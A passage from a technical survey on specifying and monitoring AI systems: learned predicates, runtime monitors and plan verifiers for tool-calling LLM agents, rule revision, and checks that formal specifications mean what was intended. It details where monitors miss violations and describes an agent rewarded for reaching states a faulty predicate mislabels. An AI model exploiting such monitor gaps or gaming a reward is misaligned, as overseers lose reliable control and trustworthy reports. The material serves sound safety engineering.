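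Street scenes were much harder. With 126 images, each labelled for 21 concepts, the score rose only from 0.08 to 0.16 and varied by about 0.15 between runs, so a network like this is too unreliable to base a safety rule on.

Adding formulas can also remove shortcuts, provided the formulas break the symmetry that allows them. In an example from Marconato and colleagues, a network learns from two pairs of digit images, 4 and 5 labelled with their sum, 9, and 3 and 2 labelled with their sum, 5. They propose adding the products, 20 and 6, as labels and say this leaves only the correct reading. This is wrong, because products ignore order just as sums do. The network can still swap 4 and 5, or 2 and 3. Adding a third label, whether the first digit is larger than the second, rules out both swaps.

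For the car, Marconato and colleagues suggest the rule that a light is never red and green at once. A network that reports pedestrians as red lights breaks this rule whenever a pedestrian appears beside a green light. But a network that reports every red light as a pedestrian, and never reports "red light", still satisfies both rules. Their overview lists no benchmark results for such remedies.

If labels are scarce, comparing several networks can show which predicates to label first. Marconato and colleagues describe a method called bears, which trains each network to get the verdicts right while rewarding it for labelling images differently from the others. One network may report pedestrians as red lights while another reports red lights as pedestrians, yet all agree on green lights because the verdicts determine that label. Disagreement therefore marks the doubtful predicates, and labelling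 those first repaired shortcuts with fewer labels than relying on a single network's uncertainty. Five to ten networks were enough in practice. *Moose* (2026) uses five in the same way. Agreement is weaker evidence, because all the networks may have found the same shortcut.

Detecting a complete swap takes far fewer labels than preventing one. If a network were right about pedestrians 99% of the time, it would miss all three of three independently chosen pedestrians only once in a million tries. Three hand-labelled images can therefore expose the swap, and the engineer can repair it by exchanging the two predicates' names. This doesn't work for a merged predicate, because its output no longer separates the two meanings. A shortcut may also appear only in certain combinations, such as a pedestrian beside a red light, so the sample should include the combinations that matter most.

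All this assumes the formula is known. *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (2025) studies networks that learn the formula along with the predicates. It reports that labels for the predicates help here too, but that a network can label the predicates accurately and still learn the wrong formula.

### Vision-language models as labelling functions

An engineer can show a vision-language model every frame and ask in ordinary language whether there is a pedestrian in the road. Such a model has learned from captions, which use different words for pedestrians and red lights, rather than from decisions to stop or go. Marconato and colleagues expect this training to work partly like direct labels and partly like many additional tasks.

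They also urge caution, citing 2025 studies which found that these models could fail to recognise some basic visual concepts. Other work found the models inconsistent in their use of logic and concepts. Developers have since released stronger models, so an engineer should test the current model on frames from the system in question. Asking the question both ways ("Is there a pedestrian in the road?" and "Is the road free of pedestrians?") helps, because contradictory answers reveal an error without any labels.

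A capable model may also use a reasonable definition that differs from the author's. It might count a cyclist who is pushing a bicycle as a pedestrian, or leave out a person in a wheelchair. Smaller networks trained on the model's answers would learn the same definition. They would probably agree with one another about the wheelchair, so the disagreement test would not catch the mismatch with the author's definition.

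Asking a model to invent the predicates is riskier. Marconato and colleagues cite a study by Stein and colleagues (2025) in which language models wrote both the concepts and the programs that used them. The programs reached high accuracy on their tasks even though the concepts were poorly grounded.

### Predicates defined by distance

The one-image remedy defines each predicate by distance to a reference vector, or prototype. A network turns an image into a vector, and the image receives the label of the nearest prototype. Andolfi and Giunchiglia prove that one labelled image per concept can rule out as many shortcuts as labelling every image, if the images of each concept form a separate cluster. Images of single digits nearly meet this condition. A street scene contains many objects, which may be one reason the remedy helped so little with street scenes.

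Their formula for confidence can also give a high score to an image that resembles no prototype. It gives each label a weight of e^(−d²), where d is the distance to its prototype, and divides by the sum of the weights. With two labels, the confidence depends only on the difference between the squared distances. An image with squared distances of 1 and 4 gets the nearer label with a confidence of 95%, and so does an image at 100 and 103, which is far from both prototypes. An engineer should therefore also set a maximum distance beyond which the monitor reports "unknown".

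The gripper monitor of Kapoor and colleagues, described in the first section, uses a fixed distance threshold. Hoxha and colleagues point out that this approach has no certified bounds on its errors. The two-line argument about minima and maxima also applies to distances, but it requires a true score to compare with each estimate, and a distance between two vectors does not correspond to any quantity outside the network. The engineer can still bound how often the resulting yes-or-no labels are wrong by comparing them with human labels.

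To test whether the distance follows the intended feature, the engineer can photograph the gripper just before and just after it takes hold, then photograph the same grip under different lighting. If the lighting change moves the vector further than the grip does, no single threshold will work in both kinds of light.

### Training an agent against a faulty predicate

Umili and colleagues trained agents in their grid world while a network was still learning the labels. The environment gave the correct reward, and the agents used the learned labels only to track which places they had visited. They did almost as well as agents given the true labels, especially when they received their position as coordinates rather than an image. If the network swaps "gem" and "pickaxe", this does no harm in a task that treats the two alike, but it can cause errors when the network is reused for another task.

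If the learned labels determine the reward, the agent can be rewarded for reaching mislabelled states. Suppose a network wrongly labels one state in a thousand "at the charger". A test on 100 random states finds no mistake 90% of the time, but an agent that tries 3,000 states at random has a 95% chance of reaching at least one mislabelled state. If that state is easier to reach than the charger, training will favour going there, and the agent may end up doing so in every run. In that case, nearly every success the network reports is false, even though its error rate on random states is still 0.1%.

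Umili and colleagues' experiments do not test this case, because their reward never depended on the learned labels. The closest measured case in the earlier sections is Aguilar Martín's cart, whose planner steered it straight toward the wall that its prediction program left out.

As with the cart, the engineer should test the predicate on runs of the trained agent, especially those that count as successes. A second measurement that wasn't used in training makes this easier. If the camera network shows that the robot has reached its charger but the battery draws no current, the agent has probably found a mistake in the predicate.

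## Writing and revising rules for agents that call software tools

When an AI agent uses software, a language model writes a request, or tool call, such as "delete report.txt". A program executes it and returns the result to the model, which writes the next request. A monitor between the model and the tools can read each request exactly, so it can evaluate the predicate "the agent deletes report.txt" without a camera or a neural network. The rule's author still has to choose a level of detail, because the same requirement can refer to the wording of a command, the fields of a call, the order of several calls or the resulting contents of the disk.

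### One requirement at four levels

Take the requirement "do not destroy the user's data". A monitor could check any of these four rules in its place:

- *Command text:* no command contains "rm -rf", the usual Unix instruction for deleting a folder and everything in it.
- *Typed tool call:* the agent may delete only paths inside the temporary folder. A typed call has named fields with fixed kinds of values, so the monitor doesn't have to find the path in a line of text.
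- *Order of calls:* before the agent deletes a path, a backup of that path must have succeeded.
- *Resulting state:* no call may remove content outside the temporary folder unless the backup contains it.

The table shows how these rules apply to six runs. At the text level the agent deletes folders with "rm -rf", and at the other levels it uses a delete tool.

| Run | Acceptable? | Command text | Typed call | Order of calls | Resulting state |
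|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletes a temporary folder | yes | flagged | passed | flagged | passed |
| Deletes the photo folder without a backup | no | flagged | flagged | flagged | flagged |
| Backs up the photo folder, then deletes it as the user asked | yes | flagged | flagged | passed | passed |
| Backs up a folder, edits a report in it, then deletes the folder | no | flagged | flagged | passed | flagged |
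| Overwrites a report with an empty file | no | passed | passed | passed | flagged |
| Corrects a typo in a report as the user asked | yes | passed | passed | passed | flagged |

The text rule gives three wrong verdicts, the rule on typed calls gives two, the rule on order gives three, and the rule on state gives one. So a more detailed rule is not always more faithful.

The text rule needs only a string search, but it would flag an agent that searches a manual for "rm -rf" and miss any deletion that uses other words. The typed rule covers every deletion through the tool, however the model phrases it, but somebody has to build the tool and remove the agent's access to the general command line. The typed rule also blocks deletions that the user asked for.

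To check the order of calls, the monitor needs a log of the session. The rule also has to compare paths, since a backup of the photos should not permit the deletion of a report. The rule misses the fourth run because the backup is out of date by the time the agent deletes the folder. Requiring a backup made after the latest change would fix this. Adding the exception from the typed rule would remove the false alarm about the temporary folder.

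The state rule requires the most work. The monitor has to compare the disk and the backup before and after every call, and it detects damage only afterwards unless it tries each call on a copy first. The rule's one false alarm is also hard to remove, because file contents alone don't show whether a change is a correction or a loss. The author would need another predicate, such as "the user approved this change", and a way to record the approval.

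### Checking each call against the session so far

Some monitors combine these levels. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes Agent-C, whose rules mainly concern the order of calls. A rule can also compare the calls' arguments and results, and use values from the tools' databases.

In a customer-service example, the agent may look up an order only if it has already found the customer by email and the database lists that customer as the order's owner. The monitor needs access to the database to check ownership, because the session log may not record it.

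When the model writes a call, Agent-C adds it to the log, translates the log and the rules into a formula, and passes the formula to a solver. The call goes ahead if the solver finds some continuation of the session that satisfies the rules. Otherwise Agent-C discards the call and has the model write another. An agent may therefore open a file that it has to close later, because there is a continuation in which it closes the file. If the model tries to end the session with the file still open, Agent-C reports an error.

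Kamath and colleagues prove that every call Agent-C allows keeps a compliant session compliant. The proof assumes that no other process changes the tools' data. This is doubtful when the agent shares a disk with its user, who might save a new version of a file after the monitor checks the call to delete it but before the deletion happens.

A rule that can query the database may still rely partly on matching text. The shop's policy allows refunds to the original payment method or to an existing gift card. For the original method, the published formula checks the order's record, but for the gift card it checks only whether the payment method's name contains "gift_card". Another example forbids passing the path "/root" to the deletion tool. The formula compares the whole path with that string, so it doesn't restrict the deletion of any other folder. Listing the paths that the agent may delete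 would protect data better.

The tests used τ-bench, a benchmark of 115 retail and 50 airline tasks in which a language model plays the customer. Agent-C raised policy compliance from 77.4% to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7% to 100% for GPT-5. The theorem implies 100% compliance if the scoring uses the same formulas as the monitor, so this result is little evidence that the formulas are right. The share of tasks that the agents completed within the rules is more informative. It rose from 71.8% to 75.2% for Claude and from 66.1% to 70.6% for GPT-5. A smaller open-weight model, Qwen3-32B, gained much more on the retail tasks, from 25.5% to 53.3%.

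### Suggesting the next call

An agent whose call has been rejected may simply try it again. Anand, Chatzi and colleagues (2026), in *MENTOR*, therefore built a monitor that also suggests what to do next. MENTOR starts from a procedural manual written for people. Language models translate the manual into temporal logic formulas about the order of calls and constraints on the calls' arguments. (The next section examines how reliable such translations are.)

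In one example, a manual for booking business trips requires a distance check before any booking and forbids flights of less than 500 km. The formula for the distance check uses "weak until", a variant of "until" that doesn't require the awaited event to happen. The formula forbids bookings until the agent has checked the distance, and forbids them throughout if the agent never does.

Each formula also has to specify which route a distance applies to. Otherwise, a distance check for Toronto–Chicago could permit a booking from Toronto to Montreal, or a short distance on one route could rule out flights on all the others.

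A program turns the formulas into a graph in which the agent's calls alternate with the tools' responses. At each point in the graph, the program marks the calls that would break a rule immediately or make a later violation unavoidable, and the calls that bring an unfinished duty closer to completion. An agent that tries to book too early receives the relevant line of the manual and a suggestion to check the distance first. MENTOR also prevents the agent from finishing while a duty is unfinished, up to a limit on the number of calls.

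The manual's predicates sometimes depend on free text. If the distance tool returns a sentence, a language model has to label the distance as above or below 500 km. This brings back the problem of unreliable labelling functions, though on a small scale. The most expensive labelling model in the tests cost between 0.3 and 1.2 US cents per task. MENTOR does not check what the agent writes to people.

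Anand and colleagues count a task as passed only if the agent passes it in all five runs. On 44 airline tasks, MENTOR raised GPT-5.4 mini's pass rate from 34% to 61%. On 57 retail tasks, Claude Haiku 4.5 improved only from 23% to 26%, which is within the margin of error. A weak model, Llama 3.1, gained the most, rising from 0% to 76% on banking tasks.

They left another benchmark, SOP-Bench, out of their main results because its scoring program ignores the arguments of tool calls. It accepts a run that calls the right tools with the wrong values, so a good score does not show that an agent obeys rules about arguments.

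### Checking a plan before the first call

*SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) moves part of the check earlier. The agent first writes a plan in a small programming language, and Dafny, a program verifier, checks the plan before any tool runs.

Each tool has a contract that states what must be true before the call and what will be true afterwards. A payment tool's contract might require a positive amount and guarantee that the call returns a confirmation number. Policy rules cover the order of calls and can require that a value come from an earlier result. For example, the amount of a refund must depend on data from the reservation's record.

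The plan is a graph with branches because the right action often depends on what a tool returns. Dafny checks that every call meets its tool's contract, that the agent can never get stuck between steps, and that every path through the plan obeys the policy. In one example, the plan looks up a reservation and cancels it if the customer booked less than 24 hours ago. The policy also requires a check that the customer hasn't already flown. The plan omits this check, so Dafny rejects it before the reservation is cancelled.

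Planning ahead is most useful for duties. One rule in the experiments requires the agent to read a file back after writing it, which helps protect the user's data. A monitor that can only reject calls can stop a bad write, but it can't make the agent read the file back afterwards. The plan verifier can require that every successful path include the read.

An agent may depart from its plan, and some plans fail verification, so Soteria also monitors each call as it happens. On 50 airline tasks, GPT-5.4 mini still committed 12 violations with verified plans but no monitor. With the monitor it committed none, and the share of tasks completed without a violation rose from 50% to 60%. For Gemini 3 Flash, the share rose from 38% to 62%. AgentSpec, an older monitor that offers no plan to return to, reached 50% with GPT-5.4 mini and 36% with Gemini 3 Flash.

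Across 207 tasks and four models, Soteria recorded no violations. As with Agent-C, this counts only violations of the formulas that the monitor enforced. He et al. also corrected some formulas and added missing ones while auditing the results. This is good practice for a deployed system, but it makes the experiment a weaker test of whether a first set of formulas would be adequate.

Writing and checking the formulas took a few hours for each of the three benchmarks, which needed 24, 33 and 41 formulas. The running costs depend on the type of task. With Claude Opus 4.6, the cost of an airline task rose from $0.32 to $0.80, because the agent makes a new plan each time the customer replies. On long single-request tasks, where one plan is enough, the cost fell from $0.97 to $0.43.

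### A proof that holds for any model

*Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) proves a property of the software around the model, a small framework called PocketFlow that carries out the actions the model chooses. The policy allows the framework to read files only inside a workspace folder, call only tools on an approved list, and take only a limited number of steps.

In the Dafny proof, the model is a procedure with no body that may return any value of the type "Action". The verifier must therefore show that PocketFlow obeys the policy whatever action the model returns, so the proof doesn't depend on how capable the model is or how its developers trained it. As with an over-approximation, every step of the detailed program matches a step of a simpler abstract machine that never produces a forbidden event.

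The guarantee covers only the four kinds of action that the proof describes. Moon and Varshney recommend an ordinary sandbox for any other way the agent can affect the world, such as a direct Python call or a bug in the operating system.

The interface also determines how much the theorem guarantees. If no approved tool can delete or overwrite files, no model can destroy the user's data through the interface. But if the approved list includes a general command line, the proof shows only that the agent used an approved tool, and the author has to fall back on rules about command text. A narrow interface gives a strong guarantee but makes the agent less useful, because an agent without a delete tool cannot clear a full disk.

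The same project produced an example of an empty specification. Language models wrote the formal descriptions, and three automatic checks screened out trivial or undiscriminating ones. In one configuration, for an agent that retrieves documents, the generated description never added anything to a list that the safety rule mentioned. The rule applied to every entry in that list, so it was true only because the list was always empty, and the description passed all three checks and the proof. Similarly, "every deleted file had a backup" is true of any log that doesn't record deletions. An author can guard against this by asking the checker for at least one permitted run in which the agent deletes something.

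### Revising a rule from labelled runs

All these systems enforce the rules they are given. If a rule flags behaviour that nobody objects to, somebody has to rewrite it, as the robot's owner had to rewrite the ban on station 5 that was meant only for the afternoon. Ma, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *AUTOSPEC*, automate part of this work. (Their system is unrelated to the AutoSpec for reinforcement learning.)

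AutoSpec starts from expert-written rules and recorded runs that people have labelled safe or unsafe. In deployment, the labels could come from users who approve or reject an agent's actions. Each rule combines predicates about a single event, and a run counts as unsafe if any rule fires on any of its events. AutoSpec then repeats four steps.

1. Apply the current rules to all the labelled runs and collect the false alarms and misses.
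2. Look for the smallest combination of predicates that holds in the missed runs but not in the wrongly flagged ones. AutoSpec uses inductive logic programming for this, a method that learns logical rules from examples.
3. Turn these predicates into possible edits, which can add a condition, add an exception, drop a condition or add an alternative branch.
4. Test every edited version on the labelled runs, and keep the best if it improves on the current rules.

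Ma and colleagues illustrate the edits with file deletion. The first rule flags every command that destroys files. It raises false alarms when the agent deletes temporary files, so the program adds the exception "unless the target is a temporary file". The rule still misses unsafe deletions through shutil.rmtree, a Python function that removes a whole folder, so the program adds a branch that flags any use of this function. The following table shows how each version treats four kinds of deletion.

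| Deletion | Acceptable? | First rule | With the exception | With the extra branch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary file, by command | yes | flagged | passed | passed |
| User's file, by command | no | flagged | flagged | flagged |
| User's folder, by shutil.rmtree | no | passed | passed | flagged |
| Temporary folder, by shutil.rmtree | yes | passed | passed | flagged |

The last row is a new false alarm, because the exception for temporary files doesn't apply to the new branch. AutoSpec can detect this only if somebody has labelled such a run. The author should also define "the target is a temporary file" so that, for a command with several targets, it is true only if all of them are temporary.

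This loop works like the refinement loop for abstract models, except that it uses a person's label in place of the detailed model. It can therefore repair a rule that fails to express what its owner wants, but it proves nothing about behaviour that nobody has labelled.

Each rule checks one event at a time, so it cannot directly express "delete only after a backup". The rule's writer would have to build the history into a predicate, such as "this path has a current backup". Ma and colleagues allow such predicates and leave temporal operators to future work. Their recorded runs of code agents average only 1.4 events, so those experiments hardly involve order.

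### What revision achieved

The experiments used 191 runs of agents that execute Python code and 100 runs of simulated household robots. Precision is the share of flagged runs that are unsafe, and recall is the share of unsafe runs that the rules flag.

| Domain | Rules | Precision | Recall | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Expert | 0.544 | 0.974 | 31 | 1 |
| Code | Revised | 0.960 | 1.000 | 2 | 0 |
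| Household | Expert | 1.000 | 0.327 | 0 | 35 |
| Household | Revised | 0.925 | 0.942 | 4 | 3 |

The experts had made the rules for code too broad and those for household robots too narrow, and the same procedure improved both. The learning step was essential for code. When the program ranked predicates by simple coverage statistics instead, it stopped after two rounds with an F1 score of 0.20, compared with 0.98 for the full method. F1 combines precision and recall into one number:

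F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses),

where a hit is an unsafe run that the rules flag. AutoSpec selects edits mainly by this score, in which a miss counts exactly as much as a false alarm. The owner of irreplaceable files would probably want to give misses more weight.

Ma and colleagues treat the remaining errors as a guide to missing predicates. An author can check this with the test for pairs of runs that look the same in the current vocabulary. If one run in a pair is safe and the other unsafe, the vocabulary needs a new predicate. If no such pair exists, the search may have stopped too early. The household search reached its five-round limit while its score was still rising, from 0.885 to 0.933 in the last round, so more rounds might have removed some of its seven errors without a new predicate.

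Two inconsistencies make the results in the table less certain. The household figures seem to include the runs that shaped the rules, although the paper describes a test on runs that the program had not seen during revision. In the household rows, 35 misses at a recall of 0.327 and 3 misses at a recall of 0.942 both imply 52 unsafe runs, which is the total in the full household collection. The code rows are also inconsistent with each other, because the expert row implies 38 unsafe runs and the revised row implies 48.

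Better evidence comes from a separate experiment in which AutoSpec learned from 70% of the runs and was tested on the other 30%. The revised rules scored an F1 of 0.957 for code and 0.842 for household robots. The household test had only 30 runs, so its recall of 0.889 means the rules found either 8 of 9 unsafe runs or 16 of 18.

The revised rules might also raise more false alarms in real use than they did on the harmless code runs. A language model generated those runs from prompts that asked for operations similar to the unsafe ones but told it not to trigger the security predicates. Ordinary users' scripts have no reason to avoid those predicates. The paper presents the close resemblance to unsafe operations as a deliberate stress test for false alarms, which is fair for the resemblance itself, but the instruction about predicates makes false alarms less likely.

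An author should also estimate precision at the rate of unsafe runs expected in service. About half of the recorded runs were unsafe, but the proportion in service should be far smaller. The revised household rules flagged 4 of 48 safe runs, or 8.3%. If one session in a thousand were unsafe, 100,000 sessions would produce about 94 correct alarms and 8,300 false ones, so only about one alarm in 90 would be real. Users who receive that many false alarms are likely to stop reading them.

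### Completing the task safely

A monitor that rejects every call prevents unsafe actions but also prevents the agent from doing its job, so the monitor's owner also needs to know how often the agent completes tasks within the rules. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, highlights one in which blocking 94% of unsafe actions left fewer than 5% of tasks completed both safely and correctly in most settings. The survey concludes that enforcement reduces safe completion, but it rates the evidence "Very Low", its lowest rating, because nobody has replicated the figures.

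The result comes from *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026), which ran 2,970 episodes of the τ-bench retail and airline tasks with two small open-weight language models. In some episodes the agent worked alone. In others, the same model also served as a verifier, with the policy in its instructions. The verifier could reject a call up to three times per turn, after which the call went through anyway. An episode counted as a safe success if the database ended in the right state and a separate audit found no violation.

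The original figures do not show that blocking reduced the rate of safe completion, because that rate was already close to zero without a verifier. The table lists these figures beside Soteria's results, which are also limited to tasks completed without a violation.

| Study, tasks and model | Without a checker | With a checker |
|---|---|---|
| Sah and colleagues, airline, GPT-OSS-20B | 0.0% | 0.0% |
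| Sah and colleagues, airline, GLM-4-9B | 0.7% | 4.7% |
| Sah and colleagues, retail, GPT-OSS-20B | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| Sah and colleagues, retail, GLM-4-9B | 2.6% | 2.9% |
| He and colleagues, airline, GPT-5.4 mini | 34.0% | 60.0% |
| He and colleagues, airline, Claude Opus 4.6 | 52.0% | 88.0% |
| He and colleagues, retail, Claude Opus 4.6 | 46.5% | 90.4% |
| He and colleagues, long tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 | 11.6% | 18.6% |

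In the four settings that Sah and colleagues tested, the verifier either raised the rate of safe completion or left it unchanged. The largest rise was from one to seven of 150 episodes, for GLM-4-9B on the airline tasks. Episodes with checking also used between 2.0 and 2.8 times as many tokens (the units of text that a model processes), which is the "tax" in the paper's title.

The 94% also applies only to individual proposals by GPT-OSS-20B on the retail tasks. The audit found violations of the data-integrity rule in 93.7% of that model's retail episodes. If both figures counted the same violations, at least one violation would have got past the verifier in more than 600 of the episodes that had one, and the verifier would have had to stop about 10,000 others. The whole study recorded only about 2,400 sequences of rejections, nearly all containing a single rejection. The 94% must therefore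 describe a narrower set of violations than those used to judge whether an episode was safe.

The study is more convincing as evidence that checking the final state is not enough. Without a verifier, GPT-OSS-20B brought the retail database to the correct final state in 21.2% of episodes, but every one of those episodes included a violation. A rule about the final state would have passed them all. Looking up a customer's order before confirming who is asking, for example, leaves the database unchanged, so a specification that protects privacy as well as data also needs rules about the order of calls.

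The much higher figures for Soteria come from stronger models, a later version of the benchmark and a different set of rules, and the table does not show how much each contributed. But within each row the model and rules are the same, and Soteria's combination of a plan and a monitor substantially raised safe completion on the airline and retail tasks. Long tasks remain difficult. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 30.2% of them without a checker, counting runs that broke the rules, but only 18.6% with Soteria, so the agent still finds no compliant way to finish some tasks.

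## Checking that the finished specification says what was meant

A proof relates a formula to a model of a system, so it can't show that the formula matches what its author meant. Writing the intention down as a second, more careful formula doesn't help, because that formula would also have to be checked against the intention. But the author can still judge particular cases, so the checks below turn the formula into something concrete for the author to judge, such as a short trace or a robot with a broken brake.

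Suppose the owner of a warehouse robot wants it to stop within one step of the alarm sounding and stay where it is until somebody presses reset. An engineer's first draft is "always, if there is an alarm, then eventually the robot is stationary".

### Known good and known bad traces

The engineer starts with traces that the owner already knows are good or bad. In a good one, the alarm sounds, the robot is stationary at the next step, somebody presses reset and the robot moves again. In a bad one, the robot keeps driving for two steps after the alarm before it stops. The first draft accepts both because "eventually" sets no deadline. The second draft, "always, if there is an alarm, then the robot is stationary at the next step", accepts the good trace and rejects the bad one.

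Valid test cases expose rules that are too strict. In an example from *VERINA* (2025), a benchmark for verified programs, a language model wrote a rule requiring a number k to be smaller than the count of distinct elements in a list. A valid test case in which k equalled that count revealed the mistake.

Testing a specification on cases it should reject shows where it is too lenient. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that should return the largest number in a list, but whose specification requires only a non-negative result. A program that returns 0 for the list 5, 3, 7 therefore passes verification. Bad cases that are nearly acceptable are the most useful, since almost any formula rejects a wildly wrong trace.

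### Formulas that hold for an empty reason

A model checker now reports that the robot's model satisfies the second draft. The engineer also checks "always, no alarm", and the model satisfies that too, because the alarm goes off above 100°C and the model's temperature only varies between 0 and 80°C. The alarm never goes off in the model, so the second draft would have held even for a robot without brakes. When the engineer extends the range to 120°C, alarms occur and the draft still holds, this time because the robot stops.

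Logicians call such an empty pass vacuous. *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (2010) traces the first formal definition to 1994, for rules of the form "always, if p then q" in a model where p never holds. A later definition covers any part of a formula and calls a pass vacuous if replacing that part with anything else never changes the result. A program usually needs to try only the replacement that makes the formula hardest to satisfy. In the rule "always, if alarm then stationary at the next step", replacing "stationary at the next step" with "false" gives "always, no alarm". Replacing "alarm" with "true" gives "always stationary at the next step", which holds if the robot never leaves its dock.

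This test takes little computation. *LASA* (2025) quotes a bound of about one ordinary check for each part of the formula, although the test can become much harder when the same part occurs several times.

A specification can pass vacuously for a good reason. If engineers designed a reactor so that its core never overheats, "if the core overheats, shut down" is vacuous because of that design. *Robust Vacuity* also warns that the replacement test gives debatable results for some formulas, and that irrelevant changes to the model can affect it. The specification's author has to decide whether an alarm ought to be possible.

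According to *Bounded Loops* (2026), vacuity checks are standard in commercial model checkers, but the hand-written checks around AI agents have no equivalent. An engineer can build a rough vacuity check from recorded traces. For a rule that every request gets a response, *Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2016) derives a second formula, "no request occurs". A trace that satisfies this second formula provides no evidence about responses. Similarly, if a monitor finds no violation of "back up before deleting" in 10,000 sessions, but the agent deleted something in only four of them, only those four are evidence that the agent follows the rule.

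### Altering the formula or the system

Next, the engineer breaks the model on purpose by disconnecting the brakes, and the second draft fails, as it should. The engineer then repairs the brakes but makes the robot drive off one step after the alarm stops, without waiting for a reset. The second draft still holds, so it doesn't cover the reset. The third draft requires the robot to be stationary from the step after an alarm until somebody presses reset. It holds for the original model and fails for both broken ones.

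When a rule misses a deliberately introduced fault, the author has to decide whether the fault matters. For example, it may be acceptable for a robot to flash the wrong light during an alarm. The test faults should include those the owner worries about, because catching other faults is no evidence that the rules would catch these.

Checking the model against a stricter version of the formula can show whether the original allows more than the robot does. If the model also satisfies a version that requires the robot to be stationary in the same step as the alarm, the original deadline gives the robot more time than it uses. The owner may want that margin, or the engineer may have chosen the deadline carelessly.

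### Traces on which two formulas disagree

The third draft uses "until", so it requires somebody to press reset eventually. A colleague proposes a fourth draft with "weak until", which drops that requirement. In the model, somebody always presses reset eventually, so it satisfies both drafts and the model checker cannot help the engineer choose.

A program can instead search all possible traces, including those outside the model, for one that satisfies exactly one of the two formulas. It finds a trace in which the alarm sounds, the robot stops and nobody ever presses reset. The owner considers the robot's behaviour in this trace correct, so the fourth draft is the right one.

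| Trace after the alarm | Acceptable? | First draft | Second draft | Third draft | Fourth draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary, reset, moving | yes | passed | passed | passed | passed |
| Moving, moving, stationary | no | passed | flagged | flagged | flagged |
| Stationary, moving without a reset | no | passed | passed | flagged | flagged |
| Stationary forever, no reset | yes | passed | passed | flagged | passed |

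If the search finds no trace that satisfies one formula and violates the other, the two formulas are equivalent. But the search can only compare formulas that somebody has written. If both engineers had forgotten the deadline, their drafts might have agreed on every trace.

The owner in this example never had to read a formula, which is useful because people misread them. *Little Tricky Logic* (2022) studied researchers and learners through three written surveys and one round of reasoning aloud. Participants translated formulas into English, wrote formulas from English descriptions, and judged whether particular traces satisfied a formula. The study found several misconceptions that matter for learners and for designers of specification languages.

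According to Dantas and colleagues, asking the user questions also reduces the number of wrong translations that automatic translators produce, but errors persist when requirements are new or ambiguous.

### How well language models translate requirements

The same survey gives a much-quoted range of only 24.8% to 34.2% for the share of translations into a planning language that are correct. Both figures come from *Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, July 2024), and each describes a single model. When GPT-4o wrote descriptions of planning problems without being shown examples, 96.1% were well-formed and 94.4% had a solution, but only 24.8% described the right problem. Google's Gemma 2 27B reached 34.2% after training on the benchmark's data.

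The problems involve stacking blocks, carrying balls between rooms and painting floor tiles. A translation consists of a starting situation and a goal, so the figures don't directly measure how well models write safety rules. To allow for differences in wording, a grading program converts each description into a graph and tests whether the graphs represent the same problem. One common error was adding object types that the supplied definitions did not contain.

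Errors in the benchmark caused some later failures. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) tested two newer models, Haiku and Sonnet, on 100 floor-tile problems. In 58 of them, the text described the grid sentence by sentence but gave the wrong positions. Both models built the mirrored grid that the text described and solved none of these problems. Of the other 42, Haiku solved 22 and Sonnet solved 40. If the sample is typical, this defect limits a model that translates the text faithfully to about 80% on the whole test, so it explains only part of the poor results from 2024.

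Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026), in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, found an even larger problem in CLEVER, a benchmark of 161 small programs with specifications in the proof language Lean. They judged 80 of the reference specifications to be arguably wrong, and the benchmark's authors accepted every finding. Over several attempts, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a valid specification for 98.8% of the tasks but matched the reference for only 41.6%. The agents judged validity, with some inspection by the researchers, so 98.8% may be too high. In another 13 tasks, the English description could reasonably be read in a way that differed from the reference.

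Results for temporal logic are worse. *NeuroNL2LTL* produced well-formed formulas 93.7% of the time but correct ones only 27.8%. The best of the older general models in the same comparison, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with five examples, was correct 15.4% of the time. In *SCP-NL2TL* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.2 with twenty examples was wrong on 42% to 55% of instructions for signal temporal logic and 50% to 65% for linear temporal logic, depending on the number of predicates.

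A much smaller model that other researchers trained for the task was wrong only about 2% of the time. This suggests that many of GPT-5.2's errors concern the benchmark's conventions, which a specially trained model can learn. The benchmark also pairs 114 instructions with conflicting reference formulas, so no translator can get all of them right. Published accuracy therefore poorly predicts whether a particular requirement will be translated correctly, and the author should put each translated formula through the four checks.

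### Translators that can decline to answer

Wang and colleagues add a step that withholds doubtful translations of instructions into formulas. One language model turns the formula back into English, and another compares the result with the original instruction. The system also translates the instruction five times and measures how many of the formulas agree in meaning. It averages the two results to score how doubtful the translation is.

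One rejected formula puts a time limit in the wrong place. The reference formula requires the robot to be stationary from 3 to 12 time units after every alarm. The model's formula only requires it to be stationary during any alarm that sounds between times 3 and 12. If an alarm sounds once at time 0 and the robot never stops, the trace satisfies the model's formula but violates the reference. The system withheld the model's formula because its English version had visibly different timing from the instruction.

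The threshold for withholding comes from instructions with known translations. Suppose there are 600 of these and the user sets a risk budget of 10%. The system accepts as many translations as it can while

(wrong translations accepted + 1) / (600 + 1) ≤ 0.10,

which allows up to 59 wrong ones. If a new instruction comes from the same source, the probability that the system accepts a wrong formula for it is then at most 10%, averaged over the possible calibration samples. A budget of 1% would need at least 99 known translations, even if the system accepted no wrong ones.

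The 10% budget is a share of all instructions, including those the system declines. The last column shows the error rate among accepted formulas, which is the budget divided by the acceptance rate and can therefore be much higher than 10%.

| Language and translator | Accepted | Declined | Possible share of wrong formulas among those accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal temporal logic, GPT-5.2 | 34.7% | 65.3% | up to 29% |
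| Spatial logic, specially trained LLaMA | 88.9% | 11.1% | up to 11% |
| Linear temporal logic, GPT-5.2 | 0% | 100% | none accepted |

For linear temporal logic, at least 60 wrong translations tied for the best score, so no threshold could meet the budget. Calibrating separately by the number of predicates let the system answer some of the longer instructions, but it still declined all the shortest ones.

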